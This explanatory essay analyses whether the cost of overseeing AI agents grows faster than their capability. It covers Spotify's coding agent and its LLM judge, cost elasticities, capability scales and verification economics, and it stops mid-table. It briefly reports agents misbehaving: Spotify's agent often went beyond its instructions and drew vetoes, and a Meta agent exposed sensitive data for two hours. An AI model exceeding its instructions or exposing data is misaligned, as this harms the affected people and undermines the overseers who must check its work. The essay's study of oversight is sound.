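# Agentic overhead: does the cost of governing AI agents grow faster than their capability?

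## The claim and the costs it is about

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps towards a goal, such as editing files, running programs or placing orders. Someone has to check what it did, which takes time and money. One hypothesis is that this cost rises more than proportionally as agents become more capable, so that doubling what agents can do would more than double the cost of keeping them under control. "Agentic overhead" is a convenient label for the question of whether this is true. No paper appears to define the phrase, and it isn't any particular author's term. Several authors have published claims close to this hypothesis, supported by very different amounts of argument, but none is an established law.

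### A coding agent at Spotify

Spotify has described one deployment in enough detail to show where the costs arise. Its engineers use an internal system, Fleet Management, to make the same change across thousands of software components. In February 2025 they began looking into replacing the system's hand-written migration scripts with a coding agent that follows written instructions. By November, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes that need approval before entering the codebase). In March 2026, InfoQ reported a rate of 1,000 every ten days.

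The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment with few permissions, where it edits code and runs builds and tests. The surrounding software uploads logs and records a trace of each session. A second language model, the "judge", then compares the change with the original instruction and can veto it. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports that, across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrects itself after about half of these vetoes, so the veto stands in roughly one session in eight. Engineers on the team that owns the component review and merge the changes that pass.

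Execution cost is what Spotify pays for the model use, tools and infrastructure the agent needs to do its work. Oversight cost is what it pays for the automated judge and the engineers to review and monitor the agent's actions and output. Governance cost includes oversight plus testing before release, access control, record-keeping, compliance and incident response, so it covers the container's permissions and the stored traces. The overhead ratio is governance cost divided by execution cost, but it can use oversight cost alone where no other governance figures exist. In an invented example, a change costs $2 in model use and servers and 10 cents for the judge, and an engineer on $90 an hour spends ten minutes reading it. Oversight then costs $15.10, and the ratio on oversight alone is about 7.5. If nobody reads the change, the ratio is 0.05.

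Doing and checking are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Spotify's agent runs builds and tests to find its own mistakes, but a failed test also blocks the pull request. The consultancy McKinsey attributes about 60 per cent of the cost of an agentic task to refining answers, which means the checking, repair and rechecking that follow a first attempt. An agent with no other supervision has an overhead ratio of zero if all of that counts as execution, and 1.5 (60 divided by 40) if it counts as oversight. A workable convention is to treat the tests that any programmer would run before handing in work as execution, and to treat judgements by someone or something other than the agent about whether the work should go ahead as oversight.

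Human review is also hard to count as a cost of agents. Spotify's teams already reviewed automated changes before the company introduced its agent, and the company kept that process unchanged. Some of the cost of overseeing the agent was therefore one the company already had.

### What governance cost consists of

| Component | Who pays | Fixed or recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The deployer (the firm that puts the agent to use), in staff time | Recurs with every task that someone checks |
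| Automated monitoring | The deployer, or the model's developer where it screens its own traffic | Engineering at the start, then computing with every action |
| Testing before release | Developer and deployer | Fixed for each version; due again when the model or its tools change |
| Access control and logging | The deployer's IT and security teams | Set-up is fixed; records accumulate with every action |
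| Compliance | Provider and deployer, as the law divides it | Mostly fixed for each system, with periodic updates |
| Incident response | The deployer, and whoever the failure harms | Recurs with every failure |

Human review is the cost most directly tied to volume. Coverage is the share of an agent's actions or outputs that someone or something checks, and at full coverage every task needs its own review. Some reviews are also much harder than others. Spotify worries most about changes that pass every automated test but are still wrong, which reviewers struggle to spot across thousands of components. David Menninger, an analyst at the research firm ISG, says in ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* that manual review is typically needed only for the most complex cases, which take longest. The average review can therefore cost more even as the number of reviews falls. Reviewers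 may not think of this burden in terms of money, though. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that financial and computing costs mattered little to the oversight decisions of 17 developers who supervise coding agents. Most of them worked at well-resourced technology firms and gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the finding may not apply to a company on a tight budget.

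A monitor is an automated system that reads an agent's actions and flags those that need attention. Its costs include engineers to build it, computing power to run it, and people to review its flags. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as the ability to sort alerts.

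Testing before release would be a fixed cost only if the system never changed. Spotify built its tooling so that it could switch between agents and models, and by late 2025 it had swapped out parts several times. Each swap is a reason to test again. The monitor needs testing too, and in December 2025 Spotify had not yet invested in evaluations of its judge. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), comprehensive testing of an agent's multi-step behaviour costs so much more than testing a chatbot's single replies that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage.

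Estimates of logging overhead differ widely. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports experiments in which checking each tool call and writing it to a ledger added about 10 milliseconds to agent runs of about 60 seconds, or under 0.02 per cent. The overhead grew in line with the number of entries, and each entry took about 250 bytes. Srikumar and Nguyen expect costs to become impractical for a bank that logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. Both can be right, because writing a short record adds very little overhead, whereas a full trace is long and someone has to store and process it. In the bank's case, the data are also held by several companies that do not share them.

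Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act divides compliance for "high-risk" systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must either build in the oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent staff, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep automatic logs. Some deployers, including public bodies and firms that use AI to assess credit or insurance risk, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. This assessment is done once or periodically, but Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's behaviour may change often enough to warrant repeating it. Requiring repeat assessments would turn a largely fixed cost into a recurring one. For now, the cost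 of compliance is partly hypothetical because many agents do not count as high-risk and the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The cost of incident response depends on how often agents fail and how far the damage spreads before someone notices. Srikumar and Nguyen write that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The company pays for the investigation and repair, but its accounts don't include the harm to the people whose data was exposed. Sometimes the damage can't be undone, because a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to and an irreversible action may leave none.

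ITPro describes governance work as spread across IT, security, legal, risk and data teams, so few firms could find its total cost in a single budget line. It reckons, without giving figures, that tokens (the units in which developers charge for model use) and licences probably still cost more than governance. If so, the typical overhead ratio today is below one, though that doesn't show how the ratio will change. Governance can also delay a project's launch by months if it is added after the project is finished, according to Menninger.

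A firm can spread a fixed cost over more tasks as its agents take on more work, so the overhead ratio falls. If governance costs grow faster than capability, the growth has to come from costs that recur with each task and get larger as tasks get harder, or from supposedly fixed costs that firms must pay again with every new model.

### Published versions of the claim

The version of the claim with the most economics behind it concerns human time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying that work cannot fall as fast because verification takes human time. Human verification then becomes the scarce input that limits how much useful work agents can deliver.

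In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) writes that "governance has to scale with capability". This is a recommendation for software teams, not a prediction that costs will grow out of control. Gholinejad wants checks to cover more as agents improve, while the governance cost of each change falls. A team that achieved this would have a total governance cost that rose more slowly than its output, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The paper presents Gholinejad's own tool and reports no measured effect.

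In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) expects highly capable agents to be costly to monitor, especially if they operate at superhuman speed and scale. This claim is about the level of the cost, not how fast it grows or how it compares with the cost of running the agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues add that even effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it operates on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about continuous intervention in individual actions. Much of this loss would never be counted as a governance cost. If an agent waits an hour for approval, the wait may add nothing to the oversight budget, but the firm loses an hour of the agent's autonomous work.

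*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) makes a milder version of the claim, that agents replace the cost of coordinating people with the cost of monitoring, validating and controlling the agents. This leaves open whether the new cost is larger than the old one. Srikumar and Nguyen quote a remark by Google DeepMind, in a plan for monitoring its own internal agents, that containing and overseeing them will take "increasingly costly measures".

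Of these, only Catalini and colleagues make a claim that compares two changing costs. DeepMind implies growth but doesn't compare it with anything.

The published measure closest to the overhead ratio is the Agentic Oversight Index in *Avatar Intelligence* (2026). It distinguishes the net value of an agent's work, after subtracting the system's running costs, from the burden of human oversight relative to a person doing the job unaided. The index is deliberately a score rather than a ratio, so that human involvement counts against weak agents as well as strong ones. In a ratio, dividing a negative value by a larger amount of supervision would move the result closer to zero, so a harmful agent would seem to improve as it needed more supervision. The index and the overhead ratio are not interchangeable, because the index measures how well an agent serves its user and the overhead ratio compares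 two costs.

### What hangs on the answer

If the hypothesis is right, a firm that can afford to oversee today's agents may not be able to afford to oversee their successors. It could limit its agents to work its staff can check, and lose some of the benefit, or it could let them run with less checking. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards less checking. They argue that deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

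Limited evidence suggests that firms already check less than they might. Srikumar and Nguyen assert that companies currently choose what to monitor according to their engineering budgets rather than the risk of each deployment. A survey by HackerOne, a security company, found that 94 per cent of enterprises had expanded their AI deployments over the past year but only 66 per cent tested them regularly. HackerOne's own chief product officer reported these figures in a TechRadar column, *Why agentic AI is no longer a free magic tool*, and they do not show that cost was the reason some enterprises did not test regularly.

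Cutting back on review can also be a deliberate choice. Nearly all of Spotify's engineers now use AI coding tools, and they open pull requests 76 per cent more often than before. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes how the company responded by merging safe changes automatically and concentrating human review where it matters most. The analysts ITPro interviewed recommend much the same. Whether such a policy is prudent depends on which faults get past review, which a budget does not record.

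In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, writing about company managers, divided the cost of delegating work into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct, and the "residual loss" from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have chosen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this scheme to AI agents. Wider permissions lower the monitoring cost because the principal reviews less, but they raise the residual loss because more actions can go wrong. For AI agents, residual loss corresponds to residual risk, the expected harm from errors that remain after checking. A firm with a low overhead ratio may have found a cheap way to check its agents or may have stopped checking them, and only the residual risk distinguishes the two cases.

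## What it means for oversight cost to grow faster than capability

A power law is the simplest way to write the hypothesis as a formula:

G = a·k^b

G is governance cost, k is capability, and a is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent b is the elasticity, the percentage by which the cost rises when capability rises by one per cent. Doubling capability raises the cost by about 41 per cent if b is 0.5, doubles it if b is 1, and nearly triples it if b is 1.5. The hypothesis is that governance cost grows superlinearly, meaning that b is above 1.

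Warnings about agents seldom claim that oversight cost grows faster than capability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that oversight has grown harder as AI systems have become more sophisticated. Someone checking an older system judged a single output, such as a risk score, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow a long series of intermediate actions that arrive too fast to review properly. This is a good reason to think b is above zero, but the paper gives no growth rate, so it doesn't establish whether b is above 1.

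The elasticity can also change as agents improve. Suppose half of a $100,000 governance budget is fixed and the other half grows with an elasticity of 1.5. When capability doubles, the budget rises to about $191,000, slightly less than double. When capability quadruples, the budget reaches $450,000, more than four times the original. After the first doubling, a firm would find that its costs were growing more slowly than capability, but it would be wrong to expect that to continue.

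### Why the answer depends on the scale

Cost is measured in dollars or hours, but capability has no agreed unit. One widely used measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

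Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score for each model.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. In its January 2026 estimates, METR (2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. On the Epoch index the score rose from 125.8, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, to 150, a rise of 19 per cent. Now suppose that the cost of overseeing one task rose tenfold over the same period. The tenfold rise is an invented figure, since nobody has published a real one. The elasticity is the logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the logarithm of the capability ratio:

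- on the time horizon, b = log 10 / log 61 ≈ 0.56
- on the Epoch index, b = log 10 / log 1.19 ≈ 13

With the same two models and the same bill, the hypothesis fails on the first scale and holds spectacularly on the second. Other scales give other answers:

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio | Elasticity if cost rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, January 2026 estimates | 3.5 min | 214 min | 61 | 0.56 |
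| Time horizon, METR's earlier task set | 5.4 min | 138 min | 26 | 0.71 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 | 1.19 | 13 |
| Raw capability scores behind the index | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 4.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index minus 125 | 0.8 | 25 | 31 | 0.67 |

The last three rows conflict because the index has an arbitrary zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind the index. An AI model's predicted score on a benchmark depends on C − D, where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Adding the same number to every C and every D leaves all the differences unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero belongs. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

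Shifting a scale changes an elasticity, but stretching it doesn't, because stretching multiplies both scores by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. If Epoch AI subtracted 125 from every score, the index would describe the models as well as before, but the elasticity in the example would drop from 13 to 0.67. Subtracting 123.1 would make it 1. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to temperature, where 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because "twice as hot" only makes sense on a scale that starts from absolute zero, such as Kelvin. Epoch AI warns that absolute index values are "meaningless by themselves".

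Differences between index scores don't depend on where the scale starts, so in the example the cost rises by about 10 per cent for each index point regardless. That growth is exponential in index points, but it can still be less than proportional to the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. A cost that rises by 10 per cent a point would then rise by about 61 per cent with each doubling, which is an elasticity of about 0.7.

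Task length, output and value all have a true zero, corresponding to a task that takes no time, an agent that produces nothing, and work that nobody would pay for. A doubling is therefore the same whether measured in minutes or hours, dollars or euros, and an elasticity has a definite meaning.

Task length faces a serious objection as a measure of capability, however. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. If capability is proportional to time horizon, that single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The paper suggests instead that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in time horizons might reflect steady growth in ability. It considers economic measures the least bad option.

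This matters a great deal for measuring intelligence, but less for a firm's budget. The firm wants to know how much more checking it must pay for when it delegates longer or more valuable work, and it can answer that without deciding how much more intelligent the agent has become.

The firm still has to choose length, output or value as its measure of capability, and the choice can change the result. If a task 61 times as long is worth only five times as much, an oversight cost elasticity of 0.56 against length becomes 1.4 against value. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark in which each programming task has a monetary value, OpenAI found no correlation between a task's value and a model's success rate, although value ought to be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need. METR doesn't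 explain the result.

The value of b also depends on which tasks are used to measure capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. A widening gap raises b, because the same increase in cost goes with a smaller increase in capability. If the horizon on real work had grown only eightfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the elasticity in the example would be 1.1 instead of 0.56. If the horizon on real work were always a tenth of the benchmark figure, the constant a would change but b would not.

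Measurement error is a smaller problem. The confidence intervals in METR's January table run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Even the most extreme combinations of these values give an elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.8. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, but lowering GPT-5's figure by a fifth would raise the elasticity only from 0.56 to 0.59. Estimates for the newest models are less reliable. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

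Oversight cost can rise quickly over time and still grow more slowly than capability. According to METR's January estimates, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. With an elasticity of 0.56, the cost of overseeing a task at the limit of an agent's ability would double about every eight months.

### Three versions of the claim

"Oversight cost grows faster than capability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

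In the *per-task* version, the cost of checking a task grows more than proportionally with the task's length. Suppose a one-hour task takes six minutes to check. If checking time grew in proportion, an eight-hour task would take 48 minutes to check. With an elasticity of 1.3, it would take about 90 minutes, so the firm would spend nearly twice as much time checking each hour of delegated work.

Cutting an eight-hour task into eight one-hour tasks sometimes works, but the tasks that the time horizon is based on are hard to split. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By the same reasoning, METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. An agent that works through all of them creates a lot of checking, but this is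 not evidence for the per-task version of the claim.

A better agent may also need less help with a task of a given length, yet be no cheaper to supervise. METR's note on limitations argues that an agent which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If each takes twice as long, the firm saves nothing, and if each takes three times as long, its supervision bill rises by half.

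The *by-share* version is that the overhead ratio rises as agents improve. If governance cost grows with elasticity b and execution cost with elasticity c, the ratio is proportional to k^(b − c), so it rises whenever b is greater than c, even if b is below 1. Governance cost can grow slowly and still take a larger share if execution cost falls enough. This version includes Catalini and colleagues' argument that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it.

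In the *in-total* version, an organisation's governance spending outgrows the value its agents produce. That spending depends on the number of tasks and the cost of each, plus fixed costs such as compliance. This version matters most to whoever approves the budget, because a firm can tolerate a rising overhead ratio for years if the value of the work rises even faster.

In the GPT-4 to GPT-5 example, one version can hold while the other two fail. Checking a task costs ten times as much, but the task is 61 times as long, so the per-task version fails. If cheaper computing limits the rise in execution cost to a factor of three, the overhead ratio more than triples, and the by-share version holds. If the longer tasks are also worth 61 times as much and the firm runs the same number of them, spending on oversight falls relative to value, so the in-total version fails.

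The per-task version can also hold while the by-share version fails. An agent that rereads a growing record of its work at every step may use disproportionately more computing on long tasks. If the elasticity with respect to task length were 1.5 for execution cost and 1.3 for checking cost, a task eight times as long would cost about 23 times as much to run and 15 times as much to check. The overhead ratio would fall by about a third, even though checking cost would rise faster than task length.

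The in-total version can hold on its own. Suppose a firm has agents do 100 tasks a month, each worth $200, and each task costs $2 to run and $15 to check. Better agents make it worthwhile to delegate smaller jobs, so the firm moves to 2,000 tasks a month, worth $40 each on average. If the costs of running and checking each task stay the same, so does the overhead ratio. But monthly spending on oversight grows 20-fold, from $1,500 to $30,000, while the value of the work grows only fourfold, from $20,000 to $80,000. The firm still makes more money than before, but it has expanded into work where checking takes up more of the gain.

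### The oversight a firm needs and the oversight it buys

All three versions concern the oversight a firm needs, meaning the least it can spend while keeping residual risk at some fixed level. Accounts record what the firm actually spends, which may be a different amount, so a fall in spending can be mistaken for a fall in the oversight needed.

Gholinejad offers a simple model of how this happens. Agents propose changes to a codebase faster and faster, while reviewers can read only a fixed number. Some changes rely on outdated project knowledge, such as a design decision that someone has since reversed. A reviewer who reads one of these changes has a fixed probability of catching the problem. Once the agents outpace the reviewers, the share of changes reviewed falls, and the number of problems that get through grows in line with output.

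Gholinejad illustrates the model with made-up values. Each change relies on five pieces of project knowledge, each with a 5 per cent chance of being out of date, so about 23 per cent of changes rely on at least one outdated piece. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the affected changes they review, and the team can review 100 changes a week. If its agents produce 100, reviewers catch about 18 of the 23 affected changes and between four and five get through. If the agents produce 400, about 90 are affected, but the team can still review only 100, so reviewers catch about 18 and 72 get through, 16 times as many. Not all of these will contain errors, since outdated knowledge isn't always wrong.

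The review bill hasn't changed, so an accountant would calculate an elasticity of zero, and the overhead ratio would have fallen to a quarter of its old value if every change still cost the same to produce. The amount the team needed to spend, however, depends on what "fixed residual risk" means. If it means that the same *proportion* of affected changes gets through, the team would have to read all 400, at four times the cost, and its oversight cost would grow in line with output. If it means that the same *number* gets through each week, the team would also have to cut the reviewers' miss rate from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The cost of the oversight it needs would then grow faster than its output if more careful reading costs more per change.

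The choice between these two standards should depend on the harm an error could do. A firm whose customers each bear the cost of their own faulty orders may reasonably care about the proportion of errors. The number of errors matters more for a hospital or a power grid, where a single error could do enormous damage.

The team could also limit its agents to 100 changes a week. Its spending and risk would stay the same, but it would give up the other 300 changes. Gholinejad thinks most current practice with coding agents works this way, because people read everything and so set the pace.

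Spending data alone therefore can't show whether the hypothesis is true, and neither can a fall in how often people intervene in the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An estimate of b, the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of cost and capability, means little unless we also know the error rate after checking.

A firm may instead spend more on oversight than it needs to, because it reviews every change out of habit or because a regulation requires a check that catches nothing. Its spending would then overstate the cost of governing better agents.

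### Token bills, the alignment tax and autonomy

Much of the talk about AI agents becoming more expensive is about the cost of running them. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* cites a fall from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in the price of running a GPT-3.5-level model, yet it reports that companies' spending on language models tripled in the 12 months to the end of 2025. In one McKinsey survey, 93 per cent of respondents had gone over their AI budgets. This spending is mostly execution cost, apart from whatever share pays for models that check other models. A rise in execution cost alone works against the by-share version. In the first section's invented example, tripling the cost of running the agent would cut the ratio of oversight cost to execution cost from about 7.5 to about 2.5, although the firm would pay more overall.

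The "alignment tax" is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a model safe. If training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it slightly worse at chemistry homework, that loss is part of the tax. Paying someone to read the model's answers is instead an oversight cost. The two can move in opposite directions, because a developer that accepts a higher alignment tax may produce a model that its customers can safely check less often. A finding that safety training now reduces performance less would therefore not be evidence about b.

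Autonomy is the easiest of these to confuse with capability, partly because researchers often define it as a kind of capability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) likewise uses the word for an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. For questions of cost, it's more useful to treat autonomy as the set of actions a deployer lets the agent take without asking. A firm can require a very capable model to get approval for every command, or let a mediocre one delete files without it.

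Giving an agent more freedom to act can change the cost of overseeing it even when its capability stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an agent which only follows a predefined workflow may need minimal oversight, while one that acts independently may need more rigorous safety checks and monitoring. Wider permissions also reduce how much a firm reviews, so its spending on oversight may fall while the cost of the oversight it needs rises.

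Firms tend to give more capable models more freedom. If a firm switches to a better model and loosens its permissions in the same month, it can't tell from its oversight costs how much of the change came from the model.

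## The argument from human checking time

The most developed argument for rising oversight costs has three premises: agents' output grows with the computing power that runs them, the hours people have for checking do not, and the output is worth little until a person has checked it. If all three hold, human checking becomes the bottleneck.

Catalini and colleagues build each premise into a model of the economy. In the model, agent labour is proportional to the stock of computing. People divide a fixed amount of time among work that machines can measure, work that is hard to measure (including steering and checking agents), education and practice. Agent labour adds to output only in proportion to the "verifiable share", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check.

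The premise about value is the least secure. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely adopted AI products made things a person can check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. The premise predicts this, but early models may also have been best at making these things. Some agent work is also useful even if nobody checks it. If an agent sorts 10,000 customer comments by topic and gets 3 per cent of them wrong, the firm can still see what its customers are complaining about.

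The premise about hours is true of humanity as a whole, but a single firm can hire more reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on six-minute checks, so together they check 3,000 tasks a week. If the firm's agents go from 3,000 tasks a week to 30,000, these ten people can check only a tenth of the work, and checking all of it would take a hundred people. That would be a serious staffing problem, but the cost would rise tenfold for ten times the output, which is an elasticity of exactly 1.

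On the three premises alone, cost therefore grows in proportion to output. It grows faster than output only if each check takes more work as agents improve or an hour of checking becomes more expensive. Pay could rise if many firms hired reviewers at once. Suppose a 10 per cent rise in pay attracts about 20 per cent more hours of checking. Doubling the hours would then raise pay by about 41 per cent and the total bill 2.8-fold, an elasticity of 1.5. A firm that expanded alone would pay the going rate, so its elasticity would still be 1.

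### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is

c_A = H / (K_C · (A + K_IP))

H is the task's "intrinsic information entropy", a stand-in for how many different things an agent would need to measure to do the task well. K_C is the stock of computing. A is public knowledge, such as published papers and openly released models, and K_IP is proprietary knowledge, such as a firm's own data and records. Doubling the computing halves the cost, and doubling the knowledge as well cuts it to a quarter.

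The cost for a person to verify the task is

c_H = w(S) · t_fb / S

S is the checker's stock of experience, and w(S) is the wage of someone with that much experience. The remaining term, t_fb, is the feedback latency, or how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. This is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. In a hypothetical example, an expert with an hourly wage of $150 and an experience score of 10 checks work whose result takes 40 hours to appear, and the check costs $600. If the result took 80 hours to appear, the check would cost $1,200.

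The latency term covers more than working time. Catalini and colleagues treat the checker as answerable for the outcome until it is known, so a long wait raises c_H even if the reading takes an hour. This makes c_H broader than the cost of oversight. If a fund reviews an investment for a day and learns five years later whether it was sound, the oversight took one day, and the five years of exposure are closer to residual risk.

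Computing power affects the cost of automating a task but not the cost of verifying it. If computing power doubles three times, automating the task costs an eighth as much, so the ratio of verification cost to automation cost rises eightfold, as the by-share version of the hypothesis predicts. But the cost of verifying a given task does not rise, so its elasticity with respect to computing power is zero.

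The cost of checking can grow superlinearly because of wages. Experts with more experience work faster, which lowers the cost of a check, but they also earn more, which raises it. Catalini and colleagues write that the premium for scarce expertise often "scales super-linearly", and they warn of a "verification cost disease" if pay rises faster than speed. Suppose the firm in the example replaces its expert with one who has twice the experience. The check costs $300 if the new expert earns the same wage, $600 if the wage is double and $900 if it is triple.

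This assumption about pay is not based on wage data, and even a steep wage curve would not be enough to show that checking costs grow faster than capability. That also depends on how much more experience is needed to check a better agent's work. Suppose that each doubling of experience raises the cost of a check by 41 per cent, because the wage nearly triples while the time only halves. If an agent twice as capable needs a checker with twice the experience, the elasticity is 0.5, so the cost grows more slowly than capability. If the better agent's work also takes twice as long to show its results, the elasticity is 1.5. Feedback latency therefore matters at least as much as wages, and the model takes it as given for each task.

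### If fewer people learn to check

The model contains another route to higher costs, which works even if wages stay put. People become experts by doing the work, and agents take over the routine tasks that beginners learn on. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplified version of their model, experience builds up through measurable work and deliberate practice and fades at a constant rate. In the long run it settles at

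S* = (T_m + T_sim) / d

where T_m is the time people spend on measurable work, T_sim is the time they spend on practice, such as simulated cases, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If agents take over half the measurable work and nobody practises at all, experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much.

In the simplified model, the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people grows in proportion to computing power until it reaches 100 per cent. In one of the paper's illustrations, human time on measurable work falls in step as that share rises. If m is the share and nobody practises, the elasticity of the cost of a check with respect to computing power is then m / (1 − m). This is 0.33 when agents are cheaper for a quarter of tasks, 1 when they are cheaper for half, and 4 when they are cheaper for 80 per cent. The cost of a check therefore grows faster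 than computing power once agents are cheaper for more than half of tasks.

This result comes closer to deriving superlinear growth than the argument from wages does, but it is fragile. It describes the long-run level of experience, and today's experts will keep their skills for years. Practice can also cancel the effect. If people practise for an hour for every hour of routine work they lose, their experience stays constant, and so does the time each check takes. Someone has to pay for the practice, but that cost grows only in proportion to the amount of work automated.

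Some evidence suggests that the supply of beginners is shrinking. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to others. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 per cent for the most exposed jobs. These figures are about hiring, and do not show that checking has become slower or more expensive.

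### How much of the result is a matter of definition

Catalini and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for checks that resist measurement. Once a check can be measured by a machine, as with a unit test (an automated test of one small part of a program), they count it as execution. Verification therefore cannot become cheaper by becoming measurable, because a measurable check no longer counts as verification.

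Automating easy checks can greatly increase the average verification time even as total checking time falls. Suppose a firm's staff check 100 tasks a week. Ninety of the checks take a minute each and ten take an hour, for a total of 690 minutes. The firm then writes tests that handle the 90 easy ones. Under this definition, the average verification time rises from 6.9 minutes to 60, but the staff now spend 600 minutes a week on checking, 13 per cent less than before.

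The same rule could reclassify the parts of Spotify's automated judge that apply measurable criteria, even though the judge would still veto the same changes. If a firm moved checks from people to machines, its measured verification cost would then fall to the cost of the checks machines could not handle, and its execution cost would rise. The firm could not tell from either figure whether the total cost of controlling its agents had gone up.

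Part of the argument survives this objection, namely the substantive claim that much valuable work will remain hard to measure and that people will not get much faster at checking it. But the formula also shows how people could get faster. Tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to follow reduce the feedback latency, and halving the latency halves the cost of the check. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools, but their proof that agents' reach outgrows what people can afford to check assumes that computing grows without limit while institutions stay fixed. They also consider using AI systems as reviewers, which would get cheaper as computing does but might miss the same errors as the agent.

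Each task in the model also has a verification budget, B, which is the most a firm will pay to have the task checked. If verification would cost more than B and the agent is cheap, the firm has a reason to use the agent anyway and skip the check. Spending on any one check therefore never exceeds B, which is another reason a firm's accounts can understate the oversight it needs.

### When output exceeds review capacity

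The earlier example of a team that can review only 100 changes a week came from Gholinejad's model. In general, the number of changes that rely on outdated project knowledge and escape review each week is

E = r · [1 − (1 − s)^n] · (1 − ρd)

Here r is the number of changes the agents make in a week. Each change relies on n pieces of project knowledge (Gholinejad writes k), and each piece has a probability s of being out of date. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a change relies on at least one outdated piece. The share of changes that someone reviews is ρ, and d is the chance that a reviewer catches a change that relies on outdated knowledge. If the team can review c changes a week, ρ is 1 until r reaches c, and c/r after that.

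With that example's illustrative values (s = 0.05, n = 5, d = 0.8 and a capacity of 100), the formula gives:

| Changes a week | Share reviewed | Changes affected | Affected changes that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 22.6 | 4.5 |
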